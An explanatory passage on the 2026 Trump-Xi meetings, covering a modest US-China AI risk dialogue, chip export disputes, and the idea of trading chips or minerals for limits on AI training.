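Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the first two meetings produced a $30 billion framework for cutting tariffs, an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027 and an agreement to communicate better about AI risks.

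The September agreement on AI was modest. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". The two governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

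Chips were a source of tension at the Shenzhen meeting, held on the day the remote-access rule took effect. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures over the new restrictions. The Chinese account of the talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Ng lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes that remained.

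None of these accounts mentions an offer of chips in return for limits on training, and neither government is known to have publicly proposed one. The accounts also don't show whether the presidents discussed limiting training at all.

Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Beijing needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and should negotiate hard before then. China could also offer minerals rather than limits on training. It had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until late November. A trade of chips for minerals, like the one Lutnick described in 2025, would be much easier to verify than one for limits on training.
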